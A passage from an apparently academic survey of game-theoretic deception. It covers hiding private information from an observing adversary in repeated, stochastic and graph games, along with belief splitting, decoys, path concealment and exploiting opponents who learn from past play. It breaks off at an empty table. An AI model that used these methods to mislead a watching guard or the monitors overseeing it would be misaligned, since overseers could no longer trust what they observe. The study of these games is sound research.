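|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful exit | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Safe route | 0 | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

By keeping the state secret from the adversary, the agent gains ¼ in the useful-exit game, 1 in the three-column game, and nothing in the safe-route game. In the first two games, an adversary who couldn't see the agent's moves would lose twice as much from not knowing the state. So watching the agent helps her in those games, even though the agent knows she is watching and chooses its moves accordingly.

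### Manipulated, but right on average

In state B of the three-column game, the agent plays row 1 a quarter of the time. When it does, the adversary's belief in A rises from ½ to ¾, although A is false. Row 2 would have left her closer to the truth, so playing row 1 is deceptive in Sobel's sense.

Yet her belief is correct as a probability. Over many such games, the true state is A in three quarters of those where she sees row 1, which is exactly what she believes. Her average belief doesn't move either, since ½ · ¾ + ½ · ¼ = ½. This holds for every agent strategy, provided that she knows the strategy and applies Bayes' rule. If the agent's play leads her to belief pₛ with probability λₛ, then

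Σ λₛ pₛ = p.

Probability theorists call a process with this property a *martingale*. In Renault's words, "the expectation of what I will know tomorrow is what I know today".

The agent has a free hand within this limit. The *splitting lemma* states that it can produce any set of beliefs whose average is p. To do so, it sends signal s in state k with probability

λₛ · pₛ(k) / p(k).

If beliefs of ¾ and ¼ are equally likely, this gives a probability of ½ · ¾ / ½ = ¾ for row 1 in state A, as in the strategy above.

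When the true state is A, the adversary's belief in A rises on average from 0.5 to 0.625, because it ends at ¾ three times in four and at ¼ otherwise. The same calculation shows that her belief in the true state never falls on average. The agent therefore can't make this adversary systematically wrong, but it can choose how much she learns and when she stops learning.

### Why the agent can't do better

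The agent can first split the adversary's belief and then ignore its secret, which earns u(pₛ) at each resulting belief. The best it can do this way is

cav u(p) = the maximum of Σ λₛ u(pₛ) over all splits with Σ λₛ pₛ = p.

This is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. With two states, its graph looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. In the useful-exit game, u is already concave, so splitting gains nothing. In the safe-route game, the graph runs from one end to the other at height 0, which corresponds to full revelation. In the three-column game, it is level between the peaks at ¼ and ¾. If the adversary's initial belief is outside that range, the graph follows u and the agent should hide its secret completely.

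Aumann and Maschler's theorem states that cav u(p) is the value of the long game, so no cleverer schedule of revelations beats a single one at the start. Renault's proof that the adversary can prevent a higher payoff has four steps:

1. Her belief in a state is always between 0 and 1 and has a constant average, so its squared changes can add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, however long the game.
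2. Over T rounds, her belief in that state therefore changes by at most √(p(1 − p)/T) per round on average.
3. In any round, the agent can earn more than u(current belief) only by using its secret, and the extra is at most M times the amount by which her beliefs change. M is the largest payoff in the matrices, ignoring signs.
4. Averaging u over beliefs whose mean is p gives at most cav u(p).

Together these show that the value of a T-round game is at most

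cav u(p) + M · Σ √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T, summed over states k.

At p = ½, the useful-exit game is worth at most 0.35 per round over 100 rounds, compared with 0.25 in the long run. Short games are better for the agent because it can use the secret near the end, when the adversary has no time left to respond. If the agent tosses a coin until the last round and then goes for the useful exit, it averages ¼ + 1/(4T) per round over T rounds, which is ⅜ when T = 2.

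The proof has her reply to her current belief, which she can calculate only if she knows the agent's strategy. But she can also secure the same value without any belief at all. She knows both matrices and sees every move, so she can work out what she would have lost so far in each state. In the useful-exit game at p = ½, she aims to keep both averages at or below ¼. If they exceed ¼ by e_A and e_B (counted as zero when there is no excess), she covers R with probability

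e_B / (e_A + e_B)

and otherwise covers L, choosing freely if neither average is too high. An average that is too high in state A thus makes her cover L more often. A theorem by David Blackwell ensures that any excess shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√T, whatever the agent does.

This protects her from an agent whose strategy she has guessed wrongly, but it may also keep her from exploiting an obvious pattern. An agent that takes L every round all but reveals that it needs L. A guard who drew that conclusion would never let it through, while one who only tracks her two averages may let it through a quarter of the time.

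### Which parts of the theorem survive

The payoff in Aumann and Maschler's theorem is a long-run average, whereas most of the tasks considered so far involve reaching a target. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend half of the theorem to every *tail-measurable* payoff, meaning one that no change to finitely many rounds can affect. An example is whether the play visits a target infinitely often. They prove that the most the agent can guarantee is still cav u(p), and that it can do so with a single revelation at the start. Spreading revelations out would not help, because the adversary could wait until they were over without losing anything.

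The other half of the result fails because the adversary may have no single strategy that limits every agent to cav u(p), so the game may have no value. Castellon Koltun and colleagues give examples, including one where the players take turns. Discounted payoffs are not tail-measurable, and neither is a payoff for reaching a target once, since one early round can settle it. The timing of a revelation matters again for tasks with these payoffs.

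The result depends less on who the adversary is. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* shows that the agent still gets cav u(p) against a succession of short-lived opponents if the players can see all past actions. A guard who reads the log is no easier to exploit in the long run if she thinks only about today than if she plans ahead. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) explains that the theorem still holds in a modified form if she sees only a signal of each action. The baseline then lets the agent use the secret in ways that her signals don't reveal.

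If the adversary has a secret too, the long game may have no value even with average payoffs. Renault gives an example from Mertens and Zamir in which the agent can guarantee itself at most −¼, while the adversary can hold it to 0 but no lower. Each player would like the other to reveal something first.

### When the secret keeps changing

A secret can also go out of date. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, study games in which the state switches between A and B at random times. The players can't influence the switches, and only the agent sees them. If state A ends at rate λ_A and state B at rate λ_B, the adversary's belief in A drifts towards

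p* = λ_B / (λ_A + λ_B)

whenever the agent reveals nothing. Even if she knows the state now, she will become unsure again, so one revelation may not be enough.

A changing state can help the agent. Suppose that in the useful-exit game both players know the state starts at A, and that it switches permanently to B after one unit of time on average. Suppose also that the agent's discount rate equals the switching rate. If the state were fixed, the agent would earn nothing because it would have no secret. When the state can change, the agent earns ⅙ by hiding the switch, because the guard gradually becomes less sure which exit matters.

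Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, as the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the agent needs only three kinds of behaviour. It can hide its information and let the adversary's belief drift. It can split her belief at the start, as in a game with a fixed state. Or it can hold her belief at one level by revealing just enough to cancel the drift, until the belief jumps at a random moment. Their algorithm starts at p* and works outwards to find the best behaviour at each belief.

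One of their examples uses the matrices [1, 0], [0, 2] in state A and [−2, 0], [0, −1] in state B, with the same rates as before. From their solution we can work out what the agent does if the state starts at A and both players know it:

1. It signals the switch as soon as it happens, but also gives false alarms, at about 0.77 times the rate of real switches. Until she sees a signal, the adversary is certain of A. Afterwards, her belief in A is 43%.
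2. It then reveals nothing for about a quarter of a time unit, while her belief drifts down to ⅓.
3. It holds her belief at ⅓ until it finally reveals that the state is B.

This earns the agent 0.077. Hiding the switch throughout or announcing it truthfully when it happened would each earn 0. As in the three-column game, the agent gains only by mixing the two. False alarms make the mixture possible because the adversary can't tell them from real ones, even though she knows their rate.

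### When the players' actions change the state

The players in these Markov games can't affect the state. A *one-sided partially observable stochastic game* covers cases where they can and where the adversary may not see the agent's actions, such as a pursuit or a network attack. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) describes the model and an algorithm for solving it. The state s includes the position as well as the secret. The agent sees everything except the adversary's current move. The adversary sees only her own actions and, after each round, a signal o that may depend on the state and both actions. Payoffs are zero-sum, with a discount factor γ.

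Let b be her belief over states. The agent's value satisfies

V(b) = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of { expected payoff now + γ · Σ Pr(a₂, o) · V(b′) },

where the sum runs over her action a₂ and signal o, and b′ is her belief afterwards. Here π₁ is the agent's plan for the current round, with a separate mixed action for each possible state. The whole plan matters because b′ depends on what she thinks the agent would have done in the other states. The equation weighs what the agent earns by using its information now against what it loses by changing her belief.

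V has the same shape as cav u. If we fix the adversary's strategy, the agent's best payoff is a weighted average of what it can earn from each state, with the beliefs as weights, so it is linear in b. V is the minimum of these linear functions over her strategies and is therefore concave. This leads to two kinds of bound:

- *From above*: each adversary strategy gives a linear function that V can't exceed.
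- *From below*: if we know that V is at least some amount at several beliefs, concavity means that between them it is at least the weighted average of those amounts.

In the three-column game, the two bounds meet at 1. The agent can guarantee 1 at beliefs ¼ and ¾, so it can guarantee at least 1 at ½. The adversary can hold the agent's long-run average payoff to 1 in both states at once, so the agent can't get more. Horák and colleagues measure the uninformed player's payoff rather than the informed player's, so their function is convex and the upper and lower bounds swap.

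In larger games, the bounds start far apart, and the algorithm closes the gap by following possible plays. At the current belief, it solves the round's game by linear programming, using the bound that is more optimistic for the agent. It picks the adversary action and signal that lead to the belief where the gap most exceeds the permitted error, and continues from there. It improves both bounds at every belief it visits, both on the way out and on the way back, and repeats this until the gap at the starting belief is below ε. The permitted error after t rounds is ε/γᵗ, because discounting makes later errors matter less. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, for example, the permitted error after 50 rounds is 0.13.

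Tracking histories made the hypergame planning problem very large, and a planner can avoid it by working with beliefs instead. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) introduced the first algorithm of this kind for pursuers who can't see the evader. Its values depend on where the pursuers are and where they believe the evader is, not on earlier moves. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) proved that in games of fixed length, a fully informed player has an equilibrium strategy based only on its private information and the belief that both players can calculate.

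Both players can calculate that belief because the informed player knows everything the other has seen. When both players have private observations, each needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, showed that some of the structure survives in this case. The value is concave in the probabilities of one player's private information and convex in those of the other's. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, used such properties to extend the search to these games and proved that it gets within any chosen error of the game's value in finite time.

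### When the adversary should ignore what she sees

So far, the agent has revealed its private information only through its moves. It may also be able to plant evidence, and a rational adversary then has to decide whether to consider that evidence. Hespanha and colleagues address this question using the game in which a defender divides three units between two targets and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender is the agent, since it knows where the units are. In the new version, it can leave a unit uncamouflaged for the attacker to find. The attacker can trust what she sees and avoid the target where she detects a unit, suspect a trick and strike that target, or ignore the evidence and choose a target by tossing a coin.

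If the defender controls everything she sees, she loses nothing by tossing a coin. Her average loss is then the same as if she had no sensors, and the defender gains nothing by showing her a unit. More realistic sensors sometimes miss an uncamouflaged unit and sometimes find a hidden one. Suppose they find each hidden unit with probability q and each uncamouflaged one with probability r. Hespanha and colleagues call the sensors reliable if two hidden units are at least as easy to detect as one uncamouflaged unit, which means that

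2q − q² ≥ r.

Suppose the attacker's loss is 0.4 at a target with one unit and 0.8 at a target with two, and q is 30%. The defender always puts two units at one target and one at another, and can deceive the attacker by leaving the single unit uncamouflaged. Their formulas give the following results.

| Chance of detecting an uncamouflaged unit | Attacker's best policy | How often the defender shows the lone unit | Attacker's average loss |
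|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Trust the sensors | Always, though it makes no difference | 0.558 |
| 40% | Trust the sensors | Always | 0.578 |
| 51% | Trust or ignore them | Always | 0.600 |
| 90% | Ignore the sensors | 35% of the time | 0.600 |

At 40%, the defender deceives the adversary every time, but her best choice is still to trust her sensors, because they detect the stronger target slightly more often. At 51% or more, she loses 0.6, the same as she would without sensors.

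When the adversary's sensors detect a shown unit with probability 0.9, the defender needs to deceive her only about one time in three, by showing the lone unit with probability 0.35. The sensors detect the lone unit with probability 0.3 when the defender doesn't show it, so its overall detection probability is 0.35 · 0.9 + 0.65 · 0.3 = 0.51. The probability of a detection at the stronger target is also 0.51, so the adversary can't use a detection to tell the targets apart. If the defender always showed the lone unit, the adversary could cut her loss to 0.522 by striking wherever she detected something.

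*Application and Value of Deception* concludes from this game that deception doesn't depend on human error, because it occurs in an equilibrium between rational players. But it achieves less there than it would against a naive opponent. In the 90% case, an attacker who always trusted her sensors would lose 0.678 if the defender always showed the lone unit. A rational attacker loses at most 0.6, because she can always ignore what she sees. When the scope for manipulation is large, the defender does no better than against an attacker who has no sensors. Hespanha and colleagues therefore call deception useless in that case, which they find paradoxical. But the ability to deceive is still worth 0.042 to the defender, because the attacker would lose only 0.558 if camouflage made no difference to detection.

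Even unreliable sensors can be worth using when deceiving the adversary weakens the defence. Suppose her losses are only 0.2 and 0.5 at targets with one and two units, and still 1 at a target with all three. Without sensors, the defender would put all three units at one target and she would lose 0.5 on average. But three units together are easy to spot, and deceiving her by showing a lone unit requires splitting them, which protects both targets poorly. With the same sensors as in the 90% case, her best strategy is to trust them 39% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, which reduces her loss to 0.373. The chapter describes the defender as avoiding deception in this situation. However, the defender still splits its units and shows the lone one 85% of the time under the chapter's own formulas, because concentrating them too often would make the sensors even more useful to her.

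## Computing equilibrium deception on graphs

Each move on a graph changes what the players can do next, whereas players in a repeated game face the same choice every round. An agent on a graph may therefore gain most by misleading the adversary just before she commits to a route. Aumann and Maschler's theorem is about long-run averages and doesn't specify when to deceive, so the planner has to work that out from the map and the time available.

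### Strategies and beliefs that fit together

The usual solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It specifies a strategy for each type of agent, a strategy for the adversary, and her belief after every history. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Sequential rationality*: after every history, each type of agent does as well as it can from then on, and the adversary does as well as she can given her belief.
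- *Belief consistency*: her beliefs follow from the agent's strategy by Bayes' rule.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires strategies to be best only when play begins, so it may include a reply that a player would no longer want to make when the time came.

Bayes' rule cannot determine the adversary's beliefs after a move that no type of agent would make, and the *weak* version of the equilibrium does not restrict them. This does little harm in a zero-sum game because each player's equilibrium strategy still guarantees its expected payoff, although it may not fully exploit an opponent's mistake.

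The conditions are hard to meet together because the agent's best strategy depends on how the adversary will react, her reaction depends on her belief, and her belief depends on the agent's strategy. One approach is to guess the beliefs, work backwards to find strategies that suit them, work forwards to find the beliefs those strategies produce, and repeat until the beliefs and strategies are consistent. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) describes an easier case in which beliefs do not depend on strategies. Only some games have this property, and in those games the agent cannot choose how much its moves reveal.

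### Resources on decoys

In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed how to compute in one step the equilibrium of a game with simultaneous moves. The agent defends an asset placed at random at one of several candidate positions on a graph, and only the agent knows which. Each round, the adversary moves to a neighbouring position while the agent adds a unit of resources to one of the candidates. Both then see what the other did. The game ends when the adversary reaches any candidate or time runs out.

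In Pan and colleagues' test, the agent earns 1 for each unit it puts on the true asset and loses 25 if the adversary reaches that asset. A unit on a decoy earns nothing, so the agent should put one there only if that improves its chance of diverting her. They call this *purposeful deception*. Some other methods reward the agent for misleading an observer whether or not it helps the agent.

### The linear programme

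If the unknowns are the probabilities of the agent's actions, the probability of any two actions in a row is a product of two unknowns, which makes the problem hard to solve. Pan and colleagues instead use the probabilities of whole sequences of actions as the unknowns, a technique from earlier work on games with one informed player.

For each type θ, history h and agent action a₁, let z(θ, h, a₁) be the probability that the type is θ, that the agent and chance have done their part in producing h, and that the agent now plays a₁. It leaves out the probability of the adversary's own choices. These unknowns have to satisfy

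Σ z(θ, h₀, a₁) = b₀(θ) at the start, and

Σ z(θ, h′, a₁) = P(s′ | s, a₂) · z(θ, h, a) afterwards.

Both sums run over a₁, and b₀ is the prior. The history h′ follows h when the agent plays a, the adversary plays a₂ and she arrives at s′.

A second set of unknowns, ℓ(h), gives the payoff that the agent can guarantee from h onwards, multiplied by the probability of h (again without the adversary's choices). For every adversary action a₂,

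ℓ(h) ≤ Σ r(θ, a₁, a₂) · z(θ, h, a₁) + Σ ℓ(h′),

where r is the payoff for the round. The first sum covers the types and the agent's actions, and the second covers the histories that can follow a₂. The planner makes ℓ(h₀) as large as possible.

No unknown multiplies another, so this is a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve without guessing beliefs. In the solution, type θ plays a₁ with probability z(θ, h, a₁) / Σ z(θ, h, a), and the adversary's belief in θ is proportional to Σ z(θ, h, a), with both sums over a.

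The useful-exit game with two rounds and equally likely types shows how this works. Suppose each type heads for its useful exit in the first round with probability x. Wherever the guard stands, the agent earns x/2 on average in that round. After she sees it go left, the two types have weights x/2 and (1 − x)/2. In the last round each type goes for its useful exit, she covers the one with the larger weight, and the agent earns the smaller weight. The same happens if it first goes right, so the total is

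x/2 + min(x, 1 − x).

This is largest at x = ½, where it equals ¾, or ⅜ per round. The calculation never divides by the probability of a history, because an unlikely history gets less weight.

Every linear programme has a *dual* with the same optimal value, and here the dual gives the adversary's strategy. Its variables are the probabilities of her action sequences and, for each type, the most that type could earn against her. She minimises the average of these maximum payoffs, weighted by the prior. She does not have to track a belief, just as the guard in the repeated game only had to watch her two running averages.

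The number of histories limits the method. Each history needs 1 + |Θ|² unknowns, where |Θ| is the number of candidate assets. With four moves for the adversary, two candidates and no chance events, a round can multiply the number of histories by eight, so there can be up to 32,768 after five rounds and about a billion after ten. Plays that end early and positions with fewer exits reduce this number, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

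*Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) found a similar pattern in repeated games, where the programme grows linearly with the number of possible secrets but exponentially with the number of rounds. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) showed that the uninformed player can ignore its own past actions in the games it studied, which makes that player's programme smaller.

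### When the defender deceives

Pan and colleagues solved a game on a 4-by-4 grid with two candidate assets and a limit of ten rounds. Asset 1 is the real one with probability 80%. If the adversary knew which asset was real, she would go straight there and the agent would put all its resources on it. The agent would then score −19 if asset 0 was real and −21 if asset 1 was, for an expected score of −20.6. When the adversary doesn't know which asset is real, the agent's expected score is −16.68. The researchers divide the gain of 3.92 by 20.6 to get a *value of information* of 19%.

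The agent randomises in the first round, as follows.

| True asset | Agent first supplies asset 0 | Agent first supplies asset 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Asset 1 | 16% | 84% |

It therefore starts honestly about 81% of the time. If the adversary sees it supply asset 1, her belief in asset 1 rises from 80% to 92%. If she sees it supply asset 0, her belief in asset 0 rises from 20% to 53%.

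In one line of play that begins this way, both types keep supplying asset 0 until she reaches a junction, so she learns nothing more on the way. There she must choose between the two assets, and the agent's final scores depend on her choice.

| Adversary's choice | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Head for asset 0 | −19 | 1 |
| Head for asset 1 | 4 | −25 |

The two choices are equally good for her when her belief in asset 0 is 26/49, or about 53%, which is exactly the belief the agent's first move created. An agent protecting asset 1 takes a risk by pretending for so long, because it scores −25 instead of −21 if she guesses correctly, although it scores 1 if she doesn't.

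An adversary who ignores what she sees and always takes the shortest path to asset 1 also limits the agent to −16.68. If the agent knew she would do this, it would stop deceiving her and score −16. It would also score −16 if she could not see where the resources went, because acting honestly would then reveal nothing to her and asset 1 would be her best target. Deceiving an adversary who can watch gains the agent 3.92 of the 4.6 points it would gain from complete secrecy.

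Against the adversary's equilibrium strategy, an agent that is always honest also scores −16.68, and one that always supplies the decoy scores −16.88. Deception therefore earns the agent nothing extra against this strategy, but it stops the adversary from switching to a better one. If she learned that the agent was always honest, she would cut its score to −20.6.

### Hiding a destination

The linear programme needs a time limit, because a game that can go on forever has infinitely many histories. Rostobaya and colleagues avoided the problem in their path-planning game, where the attacker (here the agent) may wander as long as it likes before reaching its secret goal. They built the equilibrium directly:

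1. The defender keeps track of the closest the agent has come to the likelier goal. If a move of length w reduces that distance by d, she supplies this goal with probability d/w and otherwise supplies the other.
2. An agent bound for the less likely goal takes whichever path is cheapest against this rule.
3. An agent bound for the likelier goal sometimes follows the same path for a while before turning off.
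4. It chooses the probability of turning off so that the defender is 50% sure of each goal whenever her rule tells her to randomise.

The rule in step 1 makes step 3 possible. On the way to the likelier goal, the closest distance must fall from its initial value to zero, and the defender adds one unit on average for each unit by which it falls. The total is therefore the same on any route that avoids the other goal, so a detour doesn't leave this agent worse off.

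If the prior is 60% to 40%, the likelier type stays on the shared path past the first turning with probability ⅔, while the less likely type always stays. The likelier type's weight there is 0.6 · ⅔ = 0.4, equal to the other type's, so the adversary's belief is 50%. Only the less likely type benefits from this randomising.

On a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and this prior, the true goal received an average of 15 units when it was the likelier goal and 6 when it was the less likely one, for an overall average of 11.4. Rostobaya and colleagues then replaced the defender with one who expects the agent to move efficiently, as observers do in the formula of Savas and colleagues. The overall average allocation to the true goal fell to 11, and on grids without obstacles it did not fall at all. But the agent kept to its equilibrium strategy in this comparison, and an agent that planned around the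 defender's expectation might have gained more.

They also tested 200 random 20-by-20 grids at each of several obstacle densities, up to 40%. A path that approaches both goals at once did better than one that heads for the decoy first, and both did worse than the equilibrium. The decoy-first path did well against Savas and colleagues' passive observers, but this defender expects deception and responds to it throughout.

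As the density rose, the value of information fell on average but varied more from grid to grid. Obstacles help the agent if they keep the routes to the two goals together for longer, and hurt it if they force the routes apart early. From some starting positions, the agent's best plan is to take the shortest path to its goal.

### Hiding how the agent sees the map

In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025), the agent's secret is instead the level of detail in its map. A coarse map groups cells into regions, and the agent must use the same action probabilities in every cell of a region. Map A is coarse near the goal, and map B is coarse near the start. The agent makes six moves, the defender places one of two barriers, and the agent continues to the goal. Barrier 1 is the better defence against map A, and barrier 2 is better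 against map B.

The sequence probabilities from the linear programme work here too, apart from the rule about regions. If two histories h and h′ end in the same region, the agent must choose each action with the same probability after both:

z(θ, h, a₁) / Σ z(θ, h, a) = z(θ, h′, a₁) / Σ z(θ, h′, a).

Clearing the fractions multiplies unknowns together, so the problem becomes a *bilinear programme*. Such programmes are harder to solve, partly because a solution can be at least as good as every nearby one without being the best overall.

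In the example, the two maps are equally likely. An agent with map B always takes a certain route, and an agent with map A imitates it 36% of the time. A defender who sees this route therefore assigns map A a probability of 26%. The agent's payoffs from that point on are as follows.

| Barrier | Agent has map A | Agent has map B | Average at a belief of 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.800 | 0.095 | −0.141 |
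| 2 | 0.093 | −0.225 | −0.141 |

The barriers look equally good to the defender, and she tosses a coin. If the agent takes its other route, she knows that it has map A and places barrier 1, which leaves the agent with −0.670.

Concealment raises the agent's average payoff over the whole game from −0.978 to −0.841. Guan and colleagues report this as a 14% improvement, or 30.5% excluding the payoff from the first six moves, which is the same with or without concealment. The value of information, expressed as a percentage, therefore depends on which fixed terms the payoff includes, so percentages from different games are not directly comparable.

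The agent in this model commits to its strategy first, and the defender responds. If the defender chooses a barrier by coin toss, an agent with map A averages −0.354 on the ambiguous route and −0.670 on the other, so it would prefer always to take the ambiguous route. But she would then always place barrier 1, which would lower the agent's overall average. If the agent could not commit, she would have to place barrier 1 about 85% of the time after the ambiguous route to remove that preference.

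The prior also changes the plan. When map A has a probability of 80%, an agent with map A imitates map B only 9% of the time, which brings the defender's belief in map A to the same 26%. If the probability is 20%, both types always take the ambiguous route and the defender always places barrier 2. To raise her belief to 26%, an agent with map B would have to randomise near the start, where its coarse map might leave it stuck among obstacles.

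### When both sides have secrets

In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026), a traveller tries to cross a graph along the path with the lowest total weight, while a blocker increases the weights of some edges. The traveller hides its destination, and the blocker hides which changes it can make. Each has to use its own secret while guarding against the other's, which the paper calls counter-deception. The players take turns, and the game ends only when the traveller arrives.

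Listing every strategy in such a game is impractical. The researchers adapt a *double-oracle algorithm*, which starts with a few strategies and adds others as needed:

1. Give each player one default strategy.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players can use only actions that occur in the strategies collected so far.
3. For each player, find the best response in the full game to the opponent's solution.
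4. If neither player can gain more than a permitted error ε, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the collection and return to step 2.

The standard version assumes a game of limited length, but here the traveller might wander forever, so the default strategies have to prevent this. The traveller's default is to take the shortest path calculated as if every road had its highest possible cost, which gets it to its goal whatever the blocker does. The blocker's default is to leave the roads as they are. If one player tries an action outside the restricted game, the other switches to its default, which keeps the calculation finite.

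The researchers also prove that the algorithm stops. Each step by the traveller costs at least c, and its expected total cost is at most v. The traveller moves every other turn, so the probability that the game is still going after t turns is at most 2v/(ct). An improvement that starts after turn t gains at most v if the game lasts that long, so its expected gain is at most 2v²/(ct), which becomes negligible as t grows. Only finitely many actions can come before any given turn, so the algorithm eventually runs out of useful ones to add. The proof requires the solution of each restricted game to be accurate to within less than ε/2.

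In the paper's example, the traveller has two possible destinations and the blocker has two possible sets of changes. The table gives the traveller's expected cost.

| Who has a secret | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18.76 |
| Traveller only | 14.70 |
| Blocker only | 20.30 |
| Both | 18.41 |

Hiding its destination leaves the traveller better off by 4.06 if the blocker has no secret, but by only 1.89 if she has one. Her secret leaves the traveller worse off by 1.54 when she knows its destination and by 3.71 when she doesn't. When both players have secrets, the traveller is 0.35 better off than when neither does.

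Rostobaya and colleagues prove that if having secrets on both sides makes one player's secret worth more, it makes the other's worth less. This follows from measuring the value of information as a share of the cost without the secret. For both players, the comparison depends on whether 18.76 × 18.41 is larger than 14.70 × 20.30, so the two secrets can't both gain value.

The players also deceive less effectively when they have to protect themselves. When the traveller's strategy for the game with two secrets was used in a game where only the traveller had one, it saved just 0.32 compared with not trying to deceive, while the best deception would have saved 4.06. In the corresponding test, the blocker's strategy did 0.67 worse than not trying to deceive, while the best deception would have gained her 1.54. Part of her shortfall is unrelated to deception, because her strategy was designed for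 an unknown destination and doesn't use the fact that she now knows it.

When only the traveller has a secret, each of its types sometimes imitates the other until their routes divide. The blocker must choose which road to obstruct before learning the destination. In the path-planning game, only the likelier type randomised.

### Why maximum uncertainty is not always best

Leaving the opponent as uncertain as possible, as some earlier methods try to do, can be the wrong goal. With two types, it would mean a belief of 50%. In one version of the network game, the traveller's destination is known and the blocker is type 1 with probability 80%. Both types of blocker make the same change at the first important junction. Type 2 could make a more damaging change if the traveller already knew her type, but here it would reveal her type. The traveller therefore still believes the blocker is type 1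 with probability 80%, and has two routes to choose from.

| Route | Cost against type 1 | Cost against type 2 | Average at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through node 6 | 14 | 29 | 17 |
| Through node 7 | 53 | 17 | 45.8 |

The traveller prefers node 6 as long as it gives type 1 a probability above 12/51, or about 24%, so lowering that probability to 50% would make it less certain without changing its route. The blocker also couldn't lower the belief every time, because a Bayesian traveller's average belief must stay at 80%. With these costs, no split of that average into higher and lower beliefs would raise the expected cost above 17.

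A deceptive agent needs to know which beliefs would change the opponent's decision and whether it can produce them without giving up too much. The table compares beliefs that arise in the four games.

| Game | Secret in question | Prior | Belief the informed player induces | Effect on the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources on decoys | Asset 0 is real | 20% | 53% | Indifferent between the assets |
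| Path planning | The likelier goal is real | 60% | 50% | Indifferent between the goals |
| Map concealment | Agent has map A | 50% | 26% | Indifferent between the barriers |
| Network, only the blocker has a secret | Blocker is type 1 | 80% | 80% | Takes the safer route |

The path-planning belief is exactly 50% because a unit of resources is worth the same at either goal. In the map game, the defender starts out as uncertain as possible, and the agent benefits from making her less uncertain because barrier 1 hurts the agent more on map A than barrier 2 does on map B.

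### Hiding a type in continuous time

Milzman and Maity compute the best time to reveal a type in *linear-quadratic games*, where the players' controls affect the state linearly and the costs are quadratic. If both players know the agent's type k, a matrix Pₖ(t) gives the value of the game and both players' strategies. Pₖ(t) is the solution of the Riccati equation, a standard differential equation, solved backwards from the end of the game.

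The planner first solves this equation for each type. For a revelation time s and type probabilities π₁ and π₂, it then averages the results:

P̄(s) = π₁P₁(s) + π₂P₂(s).

This average becomes the final payoff of an earlier game in which both types must move alike, and a second Riccati equation gives the solution to that game. The planner then searches for the best s.

In their pursuit example, the agent is an evader whose controls are 1.5 times as effective along one of two axes, and the pursuer doesn't know which. Over ten units of time, the pursuer's controls weaken from about 1.0 to 0.2 while the evader's strengthen from about 0.15 to 0.8, with the changeover centred on time 5. The evader hides its preferred axis while the pursuer is strong and uses it freely once the advantage shifts. The sharper the changeover, the closer the best time to reveal the axis is to 5.

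In this model, the pursuer always either holds its prior belief or is certain of the evader's secret. The evader therefore can't reveal part of its secret by randomising, unlike the agents on graphs.

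## Deceiving an opponent who learns from past play

An agent can deceive an opponent who knows every rule, goal and action in the game if she predicts its next move from its past behaviour. A pool shark does this by playing badly until someone agrees to play for money. Ahmadi and colleagues study this kind of deception in a repeated game, where two players choose their actions simultaneously in each of T rounds and the payoff table stays the same. The adversary in their model wants to maximise her own payoff, which may or may not come at the agent's expense.

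### Learners who count

A *count-based learner* chooses her action based on how many times the agent has played each of its actions, either since the game began or in the last m rounds, and ignores the order of those moves. The main example is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), in which she picks the action that would have earned her the most against the agent's past moves and breaks ties in a fixed order. This is the best she can do if the agent draws every move from one fixed distribution, so an agent that plans its sequence of moves can exploit her belief that it does.

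In the two-route game, a guard who follows ERM covers whichever route the agent has taken more often, and covers L if the counts are equal. An agent that alternates between R and L, starting with R, gets through every time.

The baseline for the *deception bonus* is the best mixed strategy that the agent could announce in advance and keep to. Against an adversary who best-responds to the announcement, this is the agent's *Stackelberg leader strategy*, and it earns the *Stackelberg value* V per round. The bonus over T rounds is

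max over a₁, …, a_T of Σ u₁(aₜ, bₜ) − T · V,

where bₜ is the learner's response to the agent's moves before round t. The comparison is with an adversary who knows the agent's strategy, whereas the value of deception compares with one who knows the true game.

In a zero-sum game, V is the game's ordinary value. V is ½ in the two-route game, so the bonus against the ERM guard is T/2. The bonus includes any gain from simply predicting the adversary, as does the robot's advantage over the trap-setter.

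### A lure and a switch

One of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples is essentially a two-route game in which the guard can also rest. Resting earns the guard a tiny reward δ and the agent nothing. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Guard covers L | Guard covers R | Guard rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes L | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, δ |
| Agent takes R | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, δ |

No announcement earns the agent more than 0. If the agent announces a fair coin toss, the guard rests, and if it clearly favours one route, she covers that route. Against an ERM guard, who scores each action by what it would have earned her so far, the agent can instead alternate between R and L.

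| Round | Her scores for L, R and resting | Guard | Agent | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
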